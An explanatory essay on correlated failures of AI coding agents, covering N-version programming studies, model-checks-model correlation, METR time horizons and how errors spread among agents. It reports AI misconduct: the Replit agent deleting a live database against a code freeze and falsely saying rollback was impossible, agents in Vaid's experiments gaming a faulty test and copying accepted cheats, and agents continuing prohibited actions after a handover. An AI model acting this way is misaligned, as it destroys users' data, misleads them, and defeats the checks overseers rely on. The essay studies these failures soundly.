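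The totals that Ron and colleagues published imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Changing the harness or the language made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same harness, 87 of 158 pairs from different harnesses, and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages. The 200 tests were unlikely to find the fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random ones.

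Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The difference between hard and ambiguous matters to a firm that wants to prevent such failures. The researchers found that the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, where two formulas that are equivalent on paper give different results after rounding. Clearer wording would have fixed that. But the circle mistake is an error in geometry, and nothing in the specification suggested it.

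### What a vote removes

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

| Source of failures, per million inputs | Average program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
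| Other failures of the worst program | 209 | 0 |
| All other failures | 21 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all failures that occurred in only one program, but only a sixth of the failures on the shared inputs, because 31% of the groups contained at least two of the 18 affected programs. Voting is therefore of limited use against failures across many firms. If 1,000 firms had each picked one of the 48 programs at random, about 375 would have failed on each of the 419 inputs. If each firm had run three programs and taken a vote, about 313 would still have failed together.

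Voting reduced the average failure rate of the students' programs by a factor of about 17, compared with three for the agents' programs. Knight and Leveson put the students' rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote of three. When the students' programs failed together, usually only two to four of the 27 were affected, so the failing programs seldom had a majority. Results from one specification can't establish that agents generally share errors more widely than people do, but they show that more than a third of the programs can contain the same fault even when the average failure rate is low.

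A system can also run two programs and stop whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red when this happens. By Ron and colleagues' totals, both programs in an average pair written by the agents would have been wrong on about 57 inputs per million, less than half the figure for a vote of three. The system would have stopped on about 660 other inputs per million. The method therefore suits work that can stop safely, such as signalling, better than work where stopping itself does damage.

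### Twelve models and 224 problems

The anti-missile specification is a single problem, and errors in the programs written for it depend heavily on a few details of geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems like those in programming contests. Twelve models each attempted every problem five times for each combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The models wrote the programs directly, without the tools of a full coding agent. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest.

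A group of programs counted as correct on a problem if a majority of them passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs in a group came from one model, these proportions were only 0.27 and 0.24.

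The choice of model mattered much more than language or prompt. One prompt asked for unconventional solutions, but groups that mixed prompts did barely better than groups that used only one (0.44 against 0.41 for three programs). A firm that wants a second opinion therefore gains little by prompting the same model for a different approach. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five.

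Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. A firm is likely to test ordinary cases most thoroughly, so the overlap may be greatest on inputs the firm has tested less.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of checking how the values were arranged. Counting only failures on the same inputs would miss much of this similarity. Two such programs could seem to fail independently in tests and later fail together when the inputs changed.

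The choice of problems affects the results in both directions. Nogueira and colleagues excluded 342 problems as too easy, on which most programs would have been right without a vote, and 824 as too hard, many of which nearly every model probably failed. They also did not test the largest frontier models, and their twelve included older ones such as Qwen2.5-Coder. The figure of 0.44 is therefore a poor guide to how today's best agents would do on a firm's own code. The advantage of mixing models is more robust, since all twelve benefited more from being grouped with other models than with more copies of themselves.

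### The average program or the best one

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of redundancy. Ron and colleagues recommend it, while Nogueira and colleagues found that no group of models beat the best single model. In the Nogueira study, the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ron and colleagues compared groups of programs with the average program. Voting could not have beaten the best program, because 27 programs had no failures. These included all 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex harness, so a firm that used only Codex would have done better than one that took a vote among three random programs.

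Voting is more useful to a firm that cannot tell which program is best. After 200 tests, the 27 perfect programs looked the same as the 18 with the shared fault. A firm would need about 7,000 random tests with reliable answers to have a 95% chance of seeing that fault once. Voting protects such a firm against an unlucky choice, as it did with the program that failed 10,469 times, but much less against a mistake that many of the candidates share. A firm that knows which model is strongest can lose reliability by letting weaker models outvote it.

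### Pairing models with people

If models share errors because they learned from similar code, a model's program might share fewer failures with a human's program than with another model's. Almeida and colleagues tested this on three old contest problems. They took thousands of programs that people had submitted to an online judge before language models were in common use, and had 14 models write thousands more. They then paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs were wrong. This standard is easier to meet than a majority vote because it assumes that something can recognise the right answer whenever either program produces it.

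Pairing a human program with a model program usually reduced failures more than pairing two of the same kind. On the problem 3n+1, which asks for the longest of certain number sequences that start between two given numbers, the programs had an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Pairing made failure 168 times rarer for two human programs, 3,345 times rarer for two model programs and 6,342 times rarer for a mixed pair. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been 10,000 times rarer. On a second problem, Factovisors, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairing made failure 212 times rarer for human pairs, 119 times for model pairs and 407 times for mixed pairs, compared with 100,000 times under independence.

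These ratios are less impressive than they look because they depend on a few flawed programs. To reach such low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues discarded the weaker programs until nearly all of those left were perfect. On the 3n+1 problem, pairing programs written by people with programs written by small downloadable models made failure 2.9 million times rarer than the average, a figure that Almeida and colleagues call deceptive. When they kept the weaker programs, mixed pairs made failure 2.3 to 15.2 times rarer, depending on the problem.

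The results on individual tests explain why mixing can work. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for 3n+1, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with 2.5% of those from commercial models. The tests covered every combination of a first number up to 100 and a second up to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of them. Many people had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first. The models may have avoided this mistake because it appears in online discussions of the problem, which has been public for years. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, most human programs passed, but model programs failed on nearly every test, possibly because of strict rules about the output format.

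Human code is a useful second source when people and models make different mistakes. That advantage may shrink as programmers write more of their code with the same models. The benefit of mixing programming languages is also uncertain. Almeida and colleagues found large gains from pairing C++ with Java on the 3n+1 problem, but in Ron and colleagues' experiment the circle mistake appeared in all three languages.

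### When one model writes the code and another checks it

Few firms run several versions of a program. More often, one agent writes the code and another reviews it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's argument to this arrangement. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. The probability that a flaw escapes both is

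P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to overlook the same things the writer gets wrong. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Suppose the checker misses 10% of the bugs a tester planted but 40% of the writer's own, a ratio of 4. If the writer introduces a serious bug in 5% of tasks, 2% of tasks end with an undetected bug, instead of the 0.5% expected from the miss rate on planted bugs.

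Buying the two models from different vendors does not guarantee a ratio near 1. Two vendors may train on the same public code, start from related base models or use one model's output to train another. Their agents may also run in the same harness, with the same instructions and search tools. The IEEE's standard for software verification requires a checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies could meet all three requirements while licensing the same model. Ghanem also cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities and that every model made broadly the same errors.

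This is a good argument for measuring the ratio, but not yet evidence of how high it is. Ghanem presents the claim that agents which write, defend and test software will fail together as a hypothesis. The experiments on generated programs compare agents that write code with each other, and finding a bug is a different task from avoiding one. The closest evidence on checking is that the judge models graded answers like their own too generously.

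Human reviewers can lose their independence too, because they may adopt the model's assumptions if they read its verdict before forming a view. Ghanem therefore recommends that they record their own judgement first.

Some checks do not rely on a language model's judgement. A fuzzer runs a program on many unusual inputs and checks whether it crashes, and a static analyser searches the code for known kinds of error. These tools do not share the coding agent's tendency to overlook particular mistakes, but they detect only certain faults. A fuzzer would miss the circle mistake, for example, because it never crashes the program. An ordinary test with a long, flat triangle would expose the mistake, whichever model wrote the code. But if an agent also works out the test's expected answer and uses the circumcircle again, the program passes.

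A formal proof covers every input rather than a sample. A proof checker verifies that the code meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. For the circle conditions, a proof against a correct definition of the smallest circle would rule out the mistake. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, still depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system. A proof checker also doesn't verify that the specification describes what the user needs, so if an agent wrote the circumcircle into the specification, the checker would accept the faulty program as correct.

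## How errors add up when an agent works on a long task

The experiments on generated programs tested one finished piece of work at a time, but an agent's task is usually a series of steps. The agent might read a file, change a setting, run a command and use the result to choose its next action. Even if it rarely makes a mistake at any one step, the small chances of error can add up to a large chance of failure over a long task.

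### From single steps to whole tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task succeeds only if all n steps do, the chance of success is p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 90% and 37%. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

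The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, steps fail independently and nobody repairs an error. Suppose instead that one run in 100 starts with a misreading of the instructions that spoils every step, and the other 99 contain no errors. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, but 99% of runs finish without errors, compared with 37% when steps fail independently.

Repairing errors can matter just as much. If an automatic test after each step catches 90% of errors, and the agent repeats the step whenever the test fails, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly then rises from 37% to 90%. If the test catches only half the errors, perhaps because the agent wrote it with the same misunderstanding that caused them, the chance rises only to 60%. Retrying also works only for steps that the agent can undo, such as writing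 a function, and not for a payment that has already left the account.

### How METR measures time horizons

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

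*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour.

METR needed the harder tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks then in use would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set.

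Re-analyses of the older data suggest that the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

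### From 50% success to 99%

A firm would not let an agent handle payments unsupervised if half its attempts failed. But METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants the figure has to extrapolate from horizons at lower success rates.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

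S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what one would expect if a task were a chain of subtasks, all of which had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a failed one.

In this model, an agent's horizon at success rate p is the length of task it completes with probability p. It equals h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the horizon at 50% success. If h is 27 hours, the horizon is about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 23 minutes at 99% and 2 minutes at 99.9%.

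METR's data can directly test only one prediction of the constant-hazard model, that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The gap later widened. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. METR's 80% horizon for the most advanced model at about that time was 1 hour and 10 minutes. If both figures describe the same model, the ratio was about 10%, and the constant-hazard model would have overstated the 80% horizon more than threefold.

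Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling how long things last. It has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with length if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With the 50% horizon held fixed, a lower κ means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones.

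METR's curve is log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. The table extrapolates from 27 hours with all three curves. It uses κ = 0.6, which is close to the value Ord found for most models. It also uses β = 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
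|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 1.6 minutes |

The two curves give roughly the same time horizons at an 80% success rate, but their horizons differ more than tenfold at 99%. It isn't clear from the data which curve is right, since the Weibull fitted seven of Hamilton's models better and the log-logistic fitted the other seven better. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two apart at very low failure rates. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason.

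Shortening tasks may also help less than any of these curves predicts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for models barely depends on how long the task takes a human. A firm that replaced 23-minute assignments with 2-minute ones might therefore gain much less than the formula predicts.

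### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which everyday work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports success rates for tasks that the company's own researchers had given to agents. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In March, the rates had been 23% and 13%.

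These figures fit the constant-hazard model badly. With a half-life of 27 hours, an agent should complete a three-hour task 93% of the time. If it completes 46% of three-hour tasks, it should complete only 21% of six-hour ones, well below the reported 35%. Length explains less of the failure rate than the model implies, and the kind of work matters too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking a training run, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

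Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. These figures are useful evidence about unsupervised work, but they also depend on how people set tasks. If more than a fifth of the assignments were impossible as written, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

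### Whether the risk falls during a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve cannot support Hamilton's reading of a κ below 1 as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. That reading would make it reasonable for a firm to supervise the first hour of a long job and then relax.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard can seem to fall across the whole set even if it is constant within each task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, and half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, while half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of eight-hour tasks. If the risk had stayed at its first-hour level, the agent would have completed only 10% of the eight-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the eight-hour tasks the agent completes are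 easy ones. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated runs of a task give more information about how the hazard changes during it. If the hazard is constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task of twice the length. In Zhao's model, the chance that r runs of a task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task r^(1/k) times as long, where k describes how the hazard changes within the task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The implied k is about 1.6, which suggests that the risk rises as the task goes on, the opposite of Hamilton's reading.

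But this inference also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with two open reasoning models on a task in which a program could check each step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A long assignment can be harder from the first step, which could make the risk appear to rise within a task even if it did not. A firm can't tell from time horizons alone whether an agent that has worked well for ten hours is any less likely to fail in the eleventh.

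### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent reads a record of its earlier work before each step, and mistakes in that record can cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, it looks up the words it is given and adds their numbers to a running total.

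Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect on the first turn. Long inputs alone could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues also put a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors it contained, the more often the models erred on later turns. Larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the problem, and since most current agents run on such models, the effect is probably weaker today than in older systems.

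Where the effect occurs, it adds errors to runs that already contain one, but doesn't increase the share of runs that go wrong. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 3% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%. But the runs that go wrong contain 2.7 errors on average instead of 1.6, and a person who finds and fixes one error may not look for others.

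A different design avoids the problem by keeping almost no record. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made several fresh calls to a model and supplied only the information that move required. It counted the replies as votes and accepted an answer once it led by three. It also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

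The mathematics of voting shows how this is possible. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. With a required lead of k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the chance of a wrong step after voting is about one in a million, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake is about one in three. If p is 99.8%, the chance of a wrong step falls to about 1 in 124 million, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99%. Without voting, a model that was right 99.8% of the time at each step would have practically no chance of a perfect solution.

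The formula holds only if the votes are independent. On a move that the model usually gets wrong, more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win, as they do on the hard inputs for N-version programs. A few moves took noticeably more rounds of voting than others, which the paper treats as a sign of correlated errors. Discarding suspicious replies helps reduce these errors.

The puzzle is also unusually suited to the method. Every move has one right answer, the model received the strategy in advance, and the current position contains all the information the model needs to choose the next move. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the difficulty of a long task comes from steps that make sense only in light of earlier ones. An agent that debugs a large program can't discard its history so easily. The experiment is best read as evidence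 that a firm can buy very high reliability for routine work that it can divide into small, checkable steps.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how much a firm can rely on them. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, and another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The first has a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. The second will do so for 80% of tasks, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

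In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) treat reliability as separate from capability. They measure whether an agent gives consistent results across runs, withstands small changes in its conditions, fails predictably and limits the severity of its errors. They found that consistency lagged behind average accuracy as models improved. A later version of the paper corrects a mistake in how outcome consistency was calculated, so scores on that measure in earlier versions may be wrong.

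The agents METR tested fall between the two invented ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time across METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

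Consistency helps a single firm, but when many firms use the same agent, it can make them fail together. If 1,000 firms give an agent the same task on the same day and it fails at random on a fifth of its runs, about 200 firms will have a failure. If it fails on that task every time, all 1,000 will. A developer who removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones makes the agent more reliable on average, but a larger share of its remaining failures will occur together.

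### The Replit database deletion

The harm an error does depends largely on the software around the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted the app's database of executive contacts, according to a Fast Company account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and against explicit instructions.

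The freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not lock the database. The agent still had permission to delete live data, and its command took effect without anyone's approval, so no one had a chance to notice the error until after the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) lists the company's remedies, which dealt mostly with access. Replit automatically separated the development database from the live app's database, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

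Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces, although the agent had told him a rollback was impossible. Because of the agent's claim, early accounts gave the impression that the data had no backup. Masad also said that users could restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV. The agent's false claim could have done more lasting harm than its first error, since a user who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten it. A person who relies on an agent both to run a system and to explain how to repair it can lose both kinds of help at once.

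### How many serious errors a large fleet would make

No public register counts such incidents, but a rough estimate is possible:

serious errors a day = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that no one catches × share of those that do serious damage

OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day in October 2026. Suppose 100,000 people across many firms used agents that heavily, and that every hour of agent time went on one task that would take a person an hour. The agents would then attempt 4.56 million tasks a day. If the constant-hazard model holds with a half-life of 27 hours, 2.5% of those tasks would fail, or about 116,000. If one failure in 100 gets past every check, and one in 100 of those does serious damage, the agents would make about 12 serious errors a day. If half of all tasks fail, which is closer to OpenAI's experience with longer tasks,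 they would make about 230. Both one-in-100 shares are guesses, and a tenfold change in either would change the answer tenfold.

Losing twelve databases a day would be a serious problem for their owners, but it would not be a correlated failure. Spread over 2,000 firms with 50 such employees each, 12 errors a day means that a typical firm has about two a year. When one happens, the firm can get help from its suppliers, bank and software vendor, which are almost certainly working normally that day. If the errors are independent, the daily total also stays close to its average, so insurers can price the losses. A day with 30 or more errors would come less than once in 500 years.

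A shared fault changes the daily total much more than it changes the long-run average. Suppose a provider's faulty update raises the failure rate from 2.5% to 25% for one day. With the same checks in place, the fleet makes about 116 serious errors that day instead of 12. But many of those checks may be agents running on the same updated model. If half the failures get past them instead of one in 100, the number rises to about 5,800, or nearly three for every firm.

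## How one agent's error spreads to others

Agents increasingly work from what other agents have written, so one agent can build on another's mistake. The estimates for a large fleet don't include this effect, because they count each error as harm to a single firm.

### How an error gets from one agent to another

Suppose the lamp shop now has separate agents for forecasting sales, placing orders, checking orders and paying invoices. The wholesaler has started selling lamps in cartons of 100. The forecasting agent misses the change. It expects the shop to sell 10 lamps and asks for 10 units, so the wholesaler will send 1,000 lamps.

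The ordering agent gets the error in a message and has no reason to open the price list itself. The error can also spread through shared files and memory. If the forecasting agent wrongly notes there that one unit is one lamp, every agent that later reads the note starts from the same mistake. The ordering agent might then write a script that turns forecasts into orders, and an agent that buys rugs from the same wholesaler might copy it, which would spread the mistake to goods the forecasting agent never handled.

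The checking agent compares the order with the note, finds that they agree and approves it. The payment agent takes the approval as evidence that another agent checked the order against the price list, although no agent has opened the list. Correcting the original message would no longer help, because the note, the script and the approval would remain.

### When an error keeps growing

An error spreads to more and more agents when each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. This average, called m in the earlier account of cascades, depends on how many agents see the error and how likely each is to act on it. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studies ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt, an idea that passes with probability p at each contact tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. If p is one in four,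 that means more than four others.

Agents may also correct themselves, and Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include this in their model. Let β be the probability that an affected agent passes the error to a given reader in one round of work, d the number of agents that read its output, and δ the probability that it drops the error in that round. While few agents are affected, their expected number multiplies each round by

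1 − δ + βd

Suppose each agent has d readers, each reader picks up an agent's error with probability β per round, and an affected agent corrects the error with probability δ per round. An affected agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βd/δ others, so the number of affected agents grows if βd is greater than δ. With β at 5%, δ at 20% and six readers per agent, each affected agent passes the error to about 1.5 others. Halving the number of readers or doubling the correction rate lowers this to 0.75, and the error dies out. When some agents have more readers than others, the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix replaces d.

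Xie and colleagues fitted this model to four ways of connecting a team, and their estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 2.5%. Agents that adopted the planted error almost never dropped it.

The average number of others each agent affects can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how a deliberate attack spread among agents and found that a few caused most of the spread. The top three passed it directly to 19, 16 and 12 others. The average also fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained.

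A record of errors dying out is less reassuring when some agents spread errors much more than others. Suppose each affected agent passes an error to 1.6 others on average. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, 36% of errors die out by chance. If instead one agent in ten passes errors to 16 others and the rest pass on none, the average is the same, but 93% die out. A firm could then see a dozen errors die out before one reached all its agents.

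### Cheating that agents copied from one another

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models to measure how readily agents copy a bad practice. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and four-fifths of these ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests. One test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent wrote a program that returned the test's wrong answer. An ordering agent in the lamp shop would be doing the same if it entered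 a false delivery date because the order form rejected the true one.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' latest programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

That comparison could mislead, because some problems may be more tempting to cheat on, which would put more cheats in the record and also produce more new ones. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in the record and changed one thing at a time. When agents could see one accepted cheat, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. Among gpt-4.1 agents the share went up from 9% to 86%, and among gpt-5.6-terra agents it went up from 17% to 58%. The 44% is probably so high because the team instructions included a sentence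 explaining that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted. Among lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times when it could see an accepted cheat. This resistance may not extend to other versions or settings. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

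Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. One likely reason is that agents could still see the rejected program, which showed them how to get past a test that no honest program could pass. Where the tests determined the labels, honest programs were also marked as rejected, so the label did little to distinguish the cheats. However, the 34% is hard to interpret without a comparison rate for agents that saw no cheat, because 33% of agents in the first team experiment cheated while the record was still empty.

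Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results come from one programming problem. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads may depend on the task.

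Agents also tend to continue harmful work that they would rarely start. In Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they took over from an agent that was already moving towards such an action. The experiment tested a single handover, not a chain.

### From cheating to honest mistakes

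Vaid's results do not apply directly to honest mistakes. An agent that copies a cheat gains a passing score by breaking a rule it has read, while an agent that mistakes cartons for lamps gains nothing and breaks no rule that it knows of. Training a model not to cheat therefore does not protect against honest mistakes, and Claude Opus 5.5 might refuse to enter the false delivery date but still believe the note about cartons. However, an agent has no incentive to keep an honest mistake once it sees the price list.

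Xie and colleagues tested something closer to an honest mistake. They gave the first agent in a team an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many of the other agents relied on it. In five of six common frameworks for building agent teams, all the other agents did, even in some teams with a reviewer. But the notice was part of the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to obey. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. When they worded it like an official notice, it usually reached the final result. An honest mistake can also look official, for example when it comes from an out-of-date price list.

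In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents private memories and a simulated web as well as messages. Some agents promoted a total of 540 invented claims, while the others judged the claims for themselves and published articles supporting those they accepted. Up to 96% of the other agents accepted the claims, and acceptance barely fell after the promoters left. Corrections aimed at the specific claims worked better than general precautions. At best, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%.

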